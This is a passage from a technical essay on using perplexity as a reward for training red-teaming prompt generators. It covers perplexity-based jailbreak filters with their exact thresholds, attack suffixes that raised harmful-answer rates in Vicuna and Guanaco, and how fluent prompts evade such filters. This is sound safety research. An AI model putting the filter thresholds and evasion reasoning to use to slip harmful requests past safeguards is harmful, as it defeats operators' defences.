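Corbo and colleagues also provide the best evidence for using perplexity on test prompts. They compared prompts from four sources. The human reference was a set of existing questions that might provoke harmful answers. The second source was EvoTox, their system for rephrasing such questions. The two adversarial sources were handwritten jailbreak templates and AutoDAN, an automated attack that mutates existing jailbreak prompts.

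A five-gram model trained on a large collection of English novels computed the perplexity scores. A large language model was not used because such models have also learned from slang, other languages and computer code, which might distort the scores for English.

For the human ratings, they recruited 81 people from their personal and professional networks, nearly all of whom read English at an upper-intermediate level or better. Everyone answered the same 60 questions, ten for each pair of sources. Each question showed two prompts and asked which was more fluent, with five possible answers ranging from "much more" for one prompt to "much more" for the other. The table converts the answers to a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers favour the first source. Agreement among the raters is given as Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), calculated after merging the "much"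 and "slightly" answers.

| First source | Second source | Mean preference for the first | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTox | Existing questions | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| EvoTox | Jailbreak templates | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| EvoTox | AutoDAN | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Existing questions | Jailbreak templates | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Existing questions | AutoDAN | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Jailbreak templates | AutoDAN | 0.06 | 0.48 |

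All the preferences except the last were statistically significant. EvoTox prompts had perplexities close to those of the existing questions and well below those of both kinds of adversarial prompt. Corbo and colleagues conclude that the existing questions, EvoTox and the jailbreak templates rank in the same order by reader preference and by perplexity, and that perplexity from an English-only model is a reasonable proxy for fluency here.

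Perplexity and the ratings agree on the order of the three sources as groups, but two unrelated measures would agree one time in six, because three groups can be ordered in only six ways. Corbo and colleagues do not report the correlation between perplexity and ratings across individual prompts, which would be the relevant evidence for scoring prompts one at a time.

When readers compared AutoDAN's prompts with the existing questions, they agreed with one another more than in any other comparison, yet the mean preference was only 0.15 and the answers varied widely. The most likely explanation is that some AutoDAN prompts were clearly better than the questions they were paired with and others were clearly worse. An average over the whole source hides these differences, which a score for individual prompts would need to detect.

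The survey also defined fluency as the ease and clarity with which someone can read and understand a text. That is closer to readability than to naturalness, and it may count against long, elaborate jailbreak templates even when every sentence in them is well formed. Perplexity was also significantly higher for the plain-English requests in AdvBench than for EvoTox prompts. The readers saw no AdvBench prompts, so it is unknown whether they would have rated them less fluent too. A scoring model trained only on novels may give blunt instructions high perplexity because they are unusual in its training data.

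### When the lowest scores go to the worst text

Macocco and colleagues obtained a much less favourable result in June 2026. They studied methods for pushing a language model's output towards a chosen topic, such as carrots, or away from toxic language. Researchers in that field commonly report perplexity to show that the output is still fluent. They applied the methods to several open models, measured the output's perplexity with a separate 13-billion-parameter model, and used a larger model to rate the output's fluency from 0 to 2.

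To check these ratings, the researchers rated 1,200 outputs themselves without knowing where each came from. Their fluency ratings matched the model's in about 85% of cases. They then compared average perplexity with average fluency across 48 combinations of model and method, and found a rank correlation of 0. The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total words, correlated with fluency at 0.81.

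Their printed examples show what went wrong. The passage with the lowest perplexity, 4.29, just repeats that carrots are carrots. A correct but very plain description of the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A is next, at 5.15. The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit scores 17.47, and "What is the sound of the carrot?", a short, grammatical question, has the highest perplexity, 50.31.

A relation that rises and then falls can also produce a correlation of 0, so the figure doesn't show that perplexity and fluency are unrelated. It also reflects the texts tested, because several of the methods made models repeat themselves, which left plenty of text on which perplexity was bound to fail. Perplexity did better on the prompts Corbo and colleagues worked with, whose main fault was awkwardness or an odd structure. How well perplexity tracks fluency therefore depends a good deal on what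 is wrong with the bad texts in the sample.

### Repairs

SLOR corrects for rare words but rewards repetition even more than perplexity does. Once a text starts looping, the model gives each repeated word a probability near 1. If the word's overall frequency is low, each repeat adds a large positive amount to the score.

The type-token ratio catches loops that perplexity misses, but it gives a perfect score of 1 to an unreadable list of random, different words. Such a list would have a very high perplexity, so there is good reason to use both measures. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend using a collection of measures as checks on one another.

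Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, combine the two ideas in one number, the Fluency-Diversity Rate:

FDR = D² / ln(PPL),

where D is the share of two-word sequences in the text that are distinct. They compare two explanations of a credit decision. One is a list that repeats the same sentence pattern for each factor, and the other is connected prose. The list has the lower perplexity, 4.65 against 15.10, but only 62% of its two-word sequences are distinct, against 92% for the prose. Its combined score is 0.25, and the prose wins with 0.31.

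The square in the formula makes the score fall when a text is repeated. Suppose someone pastes a second copy of a text after the first, and the scoring model predicts the copy with near certainty. The total negative log-probability barely changes while the length doubles, so ln(PPL) roughly halves. The share of distinct sequences also roughly halves. These two changes would cancel without the square, but with it the score roughly halves.

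To cancel some of perplexity's biases, the same paper proposes comparing a text's perplexity before and after its sentences are shuffled. Shuffling doesn't change the length or the amount of repetition, so any rise in perplexity should come from the broken order. Perplexity rose by 52% for the prose explanation and by 40% for the list. This comparison tests whether sentences build on one another, which is only part of fluency, and it doesn't work for a one-sentence prompt.

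None of these repairs removes the preference for bland text. A prompt made of familiar phrases, each used once, has low perplexity and plenty of variety, so it still scores well on the combined measure. A ratio calculated within each prompt also cannot detect a generator that repeatedly writes the same prompt.

### Where on the scale the score is informative

Perplexity is most informative at the high end. Strings of unrelated tokens score far above ordinary prose under almost any scorer, so filters catch them, although some harmless text also scores high. In the middle of the range, length, subject and style affect scores so much that differences between prompts are a poor guide to fluency, unless the prompts are versions of the same request. At the low end, the text can be simple, clear writing or stuck in a loop, and distinguishing the two requires a second measure or a reader.

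These regions have no fixed boundaries. A GPT-2 perplexity of 300 would be normal for a well-written ten-word line but much more suspicious for a full page. A sensible comparison is with a sample of real prompts of similar length, scored by the same model. A red team could keep the generated prompts that fall within that sample's range and check them separately for repetition. Within that range, there is little evidence that a lower score means a more fluent prompt, which is a problem for any training method that rewards a generator for every further reduction.

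## The case for training a generator on perplexity alone

None of the generators described above gets its whole reward from perplexity. The nearest published case is an experiment in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, in which Jain and colleagues tested their filters from the attacker's side. They took a program that edits a string attached to a harmful request and gave it a combined loss to minimise:

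L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl,

where L_target falls as the string gets closer to preventing a refusal, and L_ppl falls as the text becomes more predictable. They list values of α from 0 to 1, and at α = 1 only perplexity remains. The string stopped helping once α rose above 0.1, and success soon fell below the rate for the same requests with nothing attached. This program edits one string at a time and trains no generator, so it is only a partial precedent.

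Training on perplexity alone is best treated as the limiting case in which harm has zero weight in the training objective. Five arguments, each with some merit, favour this approach. They concern cost, realism, filters, performance on ordinary tasks and reward hacking.

### A cheap signal at every token

In the usual red-teaming loop, the target must respond and the judge must evaluate the response before each reward can be computed, and people often have to label examples of harm to train the judge. Computing perplexity takes only one pass of the scoring model over the prompt.

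That pass takes little time. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a reference page for the chatbot guardrail library NeMo Guardrails, gives timings for checks that compute perplexity with a large version of GPT-2. Over ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens, the checks averaged 115 milliseconds on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for the same library, recommends these checks as a cheaper and faster alternative to asking a language model about every prompt.

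Perplexity also provides more information about individual tokens, because it is computed from the log-probability that the scoring model assigns to each one. A harm score is one number for the whole prompt, so the training algorithm has to estimate how much each of perhaps 50 tokens contributed to it.

Training on perplexity alone skips querying the target, but those queries are the only source of information about how the target responds. The generator would receive the same rewards whether the target refused every harmful request or none, so training would produce the same generator in both cases. If the target is also the scoring model, the reward depends on the probabilities it assigns to the prompt, but not on its response. Producing low-perplexity text also doesn't require training a generator, since any language model can do it by always picking its most likely next token.

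A red team could reply that it will test the finished prompts on the target anyway, so it can wait until then to measure harm. Perez and colleagues' untrained generator worked roughly like this, and 3.7% of its questions drew an offensive reply. Perplexity training would have to match that rate to save anything overall, but the reward does nothing to keep the rate from falling. If it fell to 1%, the team would need 100 queries to find each failure instead of 27.

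### Looking for likely failures

The realism argument is that predictable prompts resemble what ordinary users type, so the failures they expose matter more. It comes from an engineering practice called adaptive stress testing. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that testers can make almost any system fail. For example, no self-driving car could avoid an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. Testers therefore need to know which failures are likely.

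The method runs in a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each time step t, a reinforcement learning agent chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next move. A probabilistic model, built from data or expert knowledge, gives the probability p(xₜ | sₜ) of that disturbance in the current state sₜ. The agent's task is to

maximise ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the final state being a failure.

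At each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. It also receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty if the run ends safely. The penalty equals the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. If the bonus and the penalty are large enough, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then learns to find more likely ones.

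Suppose the bonus is 100 and three simulated encounters between aircraft turn out as follows.

| Encounter | Log-likelihood | Bonus or penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft pass safely | −10 | −50 | −60 |
| Collision after a late turn | −25 | +100 | 75 |
| Collision after a series of freak gusts | −60 | +100 | 40 |

The late turn wins, because it is the likelier of the two collisions.

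Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. Its deep reinforcement learning algorithm found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the earlier search method, and found them more efficiently. *ASTPrompter* applied the method to language models, treating prompts as the disturbances and unsafe text as the failure. It argues that low-perplexity prompts, besides being more realistic, are harder to filter and make better examples for later safety training.

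Someone who searches long enough can probably find a string that makes a given chatbot misbehave, so a red team needs a way to pick out the failures that users will encounter. Differences in perplexity compound with each token, so the exact wording of a ten-token prompt is 1,024 times as probable under the scoring model if its perplexity is 20 instead of 40.

But adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures, and training on perplexity alone rewards likelihood without requiring a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues call finding a failure the primary objective and likelihood the secondary one. If the agent in the table were rewarded only for log-likelihood, the safe flight would score highest.

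The choice of probabilities is another weakness. The disturbance model in a stress test is supposed to describe the real surroundings, but a scoring model reflects its training text. In *ASTPrompter*'s tests, human-written prompts had a typical perplexity of about 72 under the target model, compared with about 21 for text from the untrained generator. Rewarding low perplexity would therefore move prompts away from human writing there. The reward could also discourage typing errors, which users often make but which can sharply raise a short sentence's perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* warns against using perplexity to judge whether anyone would notice a change to a text.

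Perplexity also averages over tokens, while a stress test multiplies probabilities along the whole path. A 10-token prompt and a 100-token prompt can both have a perplexity of 20, although the exact wording of the longer one is about 10¹¹⁷ times less probable. A red team that cared about what users are likely to type would have a reason to prefer the shorter prompt, but perplexity doesn't reflect this difference.

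A team could fix the last two problems by scoring prompts with a model trained on real users' messages and by using total log-probability instead of the average. It would still need a judge that recognises failures to restore the missing condition.

### Perplexity filters

Some chatbots have a filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts before they reach the model, so those prompts can't be used to test it. For this reason, Boreiko and colleagues describe low perplexity as a de facto requirement for attacks.

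These filters date from 2023, soon after researchers published an automated search that attached garbled strings to harmful requests. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 such prompts, 79 handwritten jailbreaks and roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, while the handwritten jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, particularly single words and short phrases containing misspellings, mathematics, code or another language. A simple threshold therefore risked many false alarms.

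To reduce false positives, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on prompt perplexity and length. Machine-made attacks attach a garbled string to a complete request, so they are long, while many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are short. On test data, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 handwritten ones.

Shortly afterwards, Jain and colleagues tested filters that use perplexity alone. They considered it untenable to drop about one in ten innocent requests, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

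In October 2026, the documentation for NeMo Guardrails still listed two perplexity filters, both of which an operator has to switch on. One blocks a prompt of more than 20 words if its beginning or end has a perplexity above 1,845.65. The other blocks a prompt if its length divided by its perplexity is above 89.79. The documentation shows that the filters are available, but not how many systems use them.

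| Filter | Attacks in the test | Share caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | Garbled strings | 99–100% | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, ten-token windows | Garbled strings | 100% | 8.9% |
| NVIDIA, beginning and end | 50 garbled strings | 98% | 0.04% |
| NVIDIA, length divided by perplexity | Mixed set of jailbreaks | 31.2% | 7.4% |

The 98% detection rate was guaranteed, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 strings. The low false alarm rate is more informative, but it comes from English prompts, and the documentation warns of many more false alarms on code and other languages.

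All this is a good reason to keep a prompt's perplexity below a filter's threshold, but not to lower it further. A modern instruction-tuned model writes text that passes most such filters without further training. Perplexity filters generally don't catch fluent prompts. When Google tested one for *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, it worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that writes readable text.

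NVIDIA's length check even works against the proposal, because it blocks long prompts whose perplexity is too low. The check divides length by perplexity, so a prompt of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 40 gets a value of 50 and passes. With a perplexity of 20, it gets 100 and is blocked. A generator that kept reducing perplexity at a fixed length would eventually produce prompts that the filter blocks.

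### Familiar prompts and better answers

The fourth argument rests on experiments with ordinary tasks. Models often respond very differently to prompts that a person would consider equivalent. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) give four ways of asking what a news article is about, and the same model's accuracy ranges from 40.9% to 71.2% across them. They propose that a model does better with wording that is familiar from its training data, and they use perplexity to estimate familiarity. If this also held for harmful requests, a generator trained to produce low-perplexity prompts would write more effective ones, even if its training used no responses from the target model.

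The study tested prompts for translating single words, naming opposites and seven kinds of classification. For each task, GPT-3 paraphrased 4 to 13 handwritten prompts, and a translation system translated them into other languages and back, which gave 94 to 178 prompts per task. The study then averaged each prompt's perplexity over about 1,000 inputs and compared it with the prompt's performance on four models.

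Most correlations between a prompt's perplexity and its performance were negative, as expected. For word translation with OPT 175B, an open model from Meta, they ranged from −0.44 to −0.62 depending on the language and the type of correlation. Punctuation accounted for part of the correlation, since prompts that put the words in quotation marks had both lower perplexity and better results. Among those prompts alone, the correlations weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38.

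Gonen and colleagues also used perplexity to choose prompts. For each classification task, they compared the three lowest-perplexity prompts with the handwritten ones. The average gain was 1.8 percentage points for OPT 175B and 2.3 for Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size. Even a small gain is useful because the method needs example inputs but no correct answers. The table gives the results for OPT 175B, with rank correlations in the second column. A negative correlation means that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy.

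| Task | Correlation | Accuracy, all prompts | Accuracy, three lowest-perplexity prompts | Accuracy, handwritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 | 57.5% | 68.4% | 61.9% |
| Encyclopaedia topics | −0.42 | 46.7% | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Emotions | −0.32 | 16.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 | 66.4% | 80.6% | 70.4% |
| Grammaticality | −0.02 | 47.7% | 51.7% | 48.5% |
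| Film reviews | 0.20 | 86.2% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.23 | 51.3% | 48.4% | 50.6% |

The correlation is a poor guide to how the lowest-perplexity prompts perform. On the encyclopaedia task it was −0.42, yet the three lowest-perplexity prompts did slightly worse than the average prompt. On film reviews it had the wrong sign, yet choosing the three lowest-perplexity prompts helped. The mismatch was starkest for Bloom on AG News, where the correlation was −0.44 but the three lowest-perplexity prompts averaged 51.0%, barely above the 50.3% for all prompts and 12.5 points below the handwritten ones.

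Choosing three prompts from about a hundred is mild selection. Reinforcement learning can sample many thousands and move well beyond the original set, so there is little reason to expect the relationship to hold. Gonen and colleagues restrict their claim to reasonable prompts that describe the task, and caution that it may not hold if any sequence of tokens is allowed. They included the input when computing perplexity to tie each prompt to its task. A generator trained only on perplexity has no such constraint, and could lower perplexity by writing prompts unrelated to the task.

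Later work also found perplexity to be an incomplete measure on ordinary tasks. *FamiCom* (2024) scores prompts by both the model's familiarity with the prompt and the complexity of the question, and reports that this selects prompts better than ranking them by perplexity.

Requests that models refuse are a harder case still. On an ordinary task, a model usually responds to familiar wording by attempting the task. But safety training pairs plainly worded harmful requests with refusals, so familiar wording may well make a refusal more likely. The results from Jain and colleagues fit this explanation. Attaching a garbled string, which raised the prompt's perplexity, increased the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 5% to 79%, and the share that Guanaco answered from 31% to 96%. The string made almost no difference with Alpaca (95% and 96%), which evidently refused very little.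 *ASTPrompter* did find more unsafe responses at low perplexity, but its targets had not been through safety fine-tuning.

### No harm classifier to exploit

A generator trained on a harm classifier's scores may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, as Casper and colleagues found when a poorly matched classifier rewarded nonsense. A generator trained on perplexity alone can't learn to do this, because its training doesn't use a harm classifier. The red team still needs a judge to find out which finished prompts exposed a failure. That judge will make errors too, but the generator won't have been trained to exploit them, so the judge's results should be easier to trust.

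This is a real advantage, although perhaps a smaller one than it was, given how little reward hacking Padmakumar and colleagues saw.

The scoring model is also a learned scorer and makes mistakes. Alon and Kamfonas found one by accident. Their attack program started from a placeholder of 20 spaced exclamation marks, which was still in some prompts when the program finished. These prompts had perplexities below 18, while every garbled string they counted as an attack scored above 200. A row of exclamation marks isn't fluent, and the placeholder had no effect on the target. Repetition caused the low perplexities, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

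One can reply that perplexity's faults are at least well known. Repetition is easy to detect, and the causes of an n-gram score are much easier to trace than those of a harm classifier's score. A team could add a repetition check and then look for the next fault.

Removing the harm score also removes a safeguard against these faults. When the reward combines predictability and harm, a row of exclamation marks scores well on the first but gets nothing for the second, so the generator has less incentive to produce it. When the reward depends on perplexity alone, the same row earns a high reward.

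## What a generator trained only on perplexity would learn

The row of exclamation marks was an accident, but very similar output follows from the mathematics of a perplexity reward. A generator trained to completion on perplexity alone would write the same text every time, probably either a long repetition or an almost empty text. Adding a term that rewards variety prevents this, but at the term's most natural setting the generator becomes a copy of the scoring model.

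### All the probability goes to one text

Write q(x) for the probability that the generator writes text x, and s(x) for the score of that text. Training tries to maximise the expected score,

J(q) = Σ q(x) · s(x).

This is linear in q. It is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the largest score. It reaches that score only if all the weight is on the best text, or on texts that tie for best.

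Suppose there are only three possible texts, to which the scoring model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A generator that writes them in those same proportions has an expected score of −1.03. Moving probability from the third text to the first raises the expected score, and the gain per unit moved stays the same however little probability the third text has left. The same is true of the second text, so the expected score keeps rising until the generator writes only the first text, when it reaches −0.69.

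Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if training sampled every possible text equally often, so it does not depend on poor exploration. It would also happen with a perfect reward, because even a perfect reward has a highest value, so a generator trained on a perfect measure of fluency would still produce only one prompt. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the expected-score objective.

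### Which text wins

Which text scores best depends on whether the score is an average over tokens or a sum. Suppose each token in a five-token phrase has a probability of 0.01, and once the phrase starts repeating, every further token has a probability of 0.99.

| Length of the text | Perplexity | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens (the phrase once) | 100 | −23.0 |
| 50 tokens | 1.60 | −23.5 |
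| 500 tokens | 1.06 | −28.0 |

Perplexity keeps falling as a loop of repeated text gets longer, as it did in Wang and colleagues' repetition tests. The text that scores best on a per-token average is therefore likely to be a loop that runs to the length limit. A passage that the scoring model has memorised, such as a standard software licence, might score almost as well.

Total log-probability, by contrast, falls with every extra token, which gives the shortest permitted text a large advantage. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that was guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output and ran it on 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable German translation was an empty string. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many of the most probable ones were only slightly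 longer than that minimum.

Larger models have the same problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

They also argue that a perfect model's most probable text could be terrible. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten junk strings. A model that learned these frequencies exactly would almost never write junk, yet each junk string would be about 10¹⁷ times as probable as any particular good abstract. The more acceptable answers there are, the less probability each one gets, and the more easily a junk string can be the most probable text. This is a problem for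 writing test prompts, which is a very open-ended task.

Fixing the length helps. Yoshida and colleagues found that, for a translation model and a small story-writing model, the most probable text of a given length was nearly always fluent as long as the length allowed a complete sentence, though they could only search up to 12 tokens. A red team that fixed the length and used total log-probability might therefore avoid the empty string but still end up with a single short, fluent prompt.

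Training experiments have produced both kinds of collapse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with several rewards based on its own confidence. When the reward was the product of the token probabilities, the answers became far too short. When it was the average log-probability per token, which is log-perplexity with the sign reversed, the model padded its answers with repetition. The model being trained also supplied the probabilities, so the scores changed as it learned. A red team would normally freeze the scoring model, which removes that feedback but doesn't change which texts score best.

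### Adding a bonus for variety

The standard remedy for collapse is an entropy bonus. The entropy of the generator,

H(q) = −Σ q(x) · log q(x),

is zero if it always writes the same text and grows as it spreads its probability over more texts. With total log-probability as the score, the new objective is to

maximise E[ log p(x) ] + w · H(q),

where p(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives the whole text and w is the weight of the bonus.

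At w = 1, the two terms combine into

Σ q(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ) = −KL(q ‖ p).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore at q = p, where the generator produces every text with the same probability as the scoring model. A generator trained to this maximum would reproduce the scoring model, which the red team already has.

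For other weights, the same argument gives

q(x) = p(x)^(1/w) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A weight below 1 sharpens the scoring model's distribution, so that likely texts become likelier, and a weight above 1 flattens it. The three texts from before come out as follows.

| Weight of the bonus | First text | Second text | Third text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
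| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Changing the weight on perplexity does not change how the generator ranks texts by probability. A prompt that is unlikely under the scoring model remains unlikely relative to other prompts, however many failures it would expose.

Sharpening resembles lowering a chatbot's temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely at each step and needs no training. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) shows with a small example that the two are not quite the same. Suppose a text starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, the two possible texts have overall probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and after B they have 0.25 each. Lowering the temperature token by token leaves A and B equally likely, while squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling gives A 0.58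 and B 0.42, because A leads to the most likely text.

Zhang and colleagues hoped that sharpening the distribution over whole texts would work better, and devised a way to sample from the sharpened distribution without training. In their human evaluation, this did poorly against ordinary token-by-token methods, even after they removed the most probable texts. A red team therefore has little to gain from training a generator to sample from that distribution.

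The result at w = 1 depends on using total log-probability. If the score is the per-token average, the optimum at w = 1 gives each text a probability proportional to 1/PPL. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token texts. At most about 10¹³ of them can have a perplexity of 20 or less, since each of those has a probability of at least 20⁻¹⁰. Even if every other text had a perplexity of a million, there are so many of them that the generator would almost always write one. For texts of N tokens, the weight has to be about 1/N to recover the scoring model. A team that copied a bonus weight from another project could therefore get gibberish or a loop, depending on how that project defined its score.

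### Half of a KL penalty

The same algebra connects perplexity to the KL penalty that most prompt generators are trained with. If the scoring model is also the reference model, then

KL(q ‖ p) = −Σ q(x) · log p(x) − H(q),

which is cross-entropy minus entropy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this identity as a lemma, with the signs reversed. The cross-entropy is the part that perplexity measures, apart from the division by length. A perplexity penalty is therefore one half of a KL penalty, and it leaves out the half that rewards variety.

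| Generator | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the first text | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Copies the scoring model | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Writes all three equally often | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.07 |

Lower is better for both penalties, and the collapsed generator has the lowest cross-entropy of the three but the highest KL divergence. A team that replaced its KL penalty with a perplexity penalty, reasoning that both keep prompts natural, would remove its protection against collapse.

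A team might instead keep the KL penalty and use log-probability as the reward. With a penalty weight of β, Korbak and colleagues' general formula for the optimum gives

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + 1/β).

The exponent is always above 1, so the trained distribution is always sharper than the starting model's. At β = 1, the three texts have the probabilities in the earlier table, 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At β = 0.1, the first text gets 99.6%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that a KL penalty rules out complete collapse, because every text that the reference model can generate keeps some probability. The third text keeps some here too, but at β = 0.1 it is about 0.004%, and a red team could generate 10,000 prompts without seeing that text.

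### Giving the generator a goal

Red teams often want a generator that takes a goal, such as checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and writes prompts for it. If the score is the ordinary perplexity of the prompt, it doesn't depend on the goal, so the best text is the same for every goal. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the generator writes the same mixture of texts whether the goal concerns medicine or fraud. Even if the generator could follow goals at the start, training doesn't reward it for continuing to do so.

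The obvious repair is to let the scoring model read the goal first and to compute the perplexity of the prompt given the goal. Bayes' rule splits the new score into parts:

log p(x | g) = log p(x) + log p(g | x) − log p(g).

The first term is the old score. The middle term is new, and it is high when someone who saw only the prompt could easily guess the goal. The last term is the same for every prompt, so it makes no difference. Conditioning therefore improves the score by rewarding relevance, but the score still doesn't depend on the target's response.

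Copying a goal is the easiest way to make it guessable. Yoshida and colleagues found that when LLaMA's most probable response to an instruction was not empty, it often repeated the instruction, and one of the fine-tuned versions often returned part of it. A generator trained this way might learn to repeat its goal. If the scoring model is a safety-trained chatbot and the goal reads like a harmful request, the most likely text to follow the goal may even be a refusal. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the optimal generator is again the scoring model, now writing prompts with the goal in its context, much like the untrained baseline in *ASTPrompter*.

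In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this one, with a frozen scoring model and harmless requests. They trained models to answer requests under constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program's reward doesn't measure the quality of the answer. They tried adding a bonus proportional to the inverse of the answer's perplexity, which the starting model computed given the request without its constraints. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, with perplexities converted from average log-probabilities. Another language model rated quality from 1 to 10.

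| Training reward | Quality | Perplexity | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.98 | 4.5 | 485 |
| Constraint check only | 2.16 | 369 | 152 |
| Constraint check plus perplexity bonus | 1.91 | 2.0 | 1,677 |
| Constraint check plus bonus within a range | 4.01 | 4.1 | 550 |

The perplexity bonus lowered perplexity as intended, but the answers also became long and repetitive, and the share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71% to 18%. The bonus didn't cause the whole loss of quality, since training on the constraint check alone did nearly as much damage by making answers short and unnatural.

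The last row shows the method Yoon and colleagues recommend. It gives a fixed bonus to answers about as likely as the starting model's, and no reward to answers likelier than that model's unconstrained answer. Keeping likelihood within a range worked, but maximising it failed.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which it credits to David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Two of these mechanisms apply to perplexity.

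Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that picks players on height alone will miss some better, shorter ones, but it will probably still do better than a team that picks at random. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for a high score leads to cases that lie outside the range where the correlation held and behave quite differently. This is harder to foresee because testing on ordinary cases will not reveal it.

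Zhang and colleagues measured where the correlation stops holding for GPT-2. They asked 146 people to rate 100 passage continuations, which were chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For a 30-token continuation, the length they used in later comparisons, −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. In one of their examples, a continuation that mostly repeated the passage had a log-probability of −14, while a sensible continuation of the same passage had one of −74.

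Texts beyond the turning point made up less than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples. Someone who checked perplexity against human ratings on a few hundred of these samples would see one or two such texts, if any, and could reasonably conclude that lower perplexity was better. Training on perplexity would then push the generator towards texts beyond the turning point. The coin-flipping example suggests why there is a turning point, and *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) reports that human-like text does tend to have a log-probability close to the average for the model's own output.

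The damage depends on how large the measure's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, pushing the measure higher brings diminishing benefit but does little harm. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, and pushing the measure higher makes things worse. Zhang and colleagues' ratings look like the harmful case. Nobody appears to have measured how perplexity's errors are distributed on test prompts, but a loop can be as predictable as the length limit allows and still be worthless to read, so there is little reason to expect the milder case.

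### Exploiting the scoring model

Repetitive loops can score a low perplexity even when the scoring model is accurate, because a phrase that has appeared ten times is likely to appear again. The fault lies in using predictability as a stand-in for fluency. An optimiser can also find text to which the scoring model wrongly gives a high probability. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) found that optimised text could score a low perplexity while reading as nonsense, and that averaging several scoring models reduced this. A forum comment about adversarial training at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a similar effect when the scoring model was small.

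Averaging perplexity across scoring models does not discourage repetition, because repeated text is predictable and every model gives it low perplexity. A larger scoring model has the same limitation, and its perplexity might even drop after fewer repetitions.

A bigram model's scores are easier to trace, but the long text it gives the lowest perplexity is no better. That text is a cycle of tokens that reliably follow one another, which could be a row of dashes if the model was trained on web pages.

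### Why real training might not get that far

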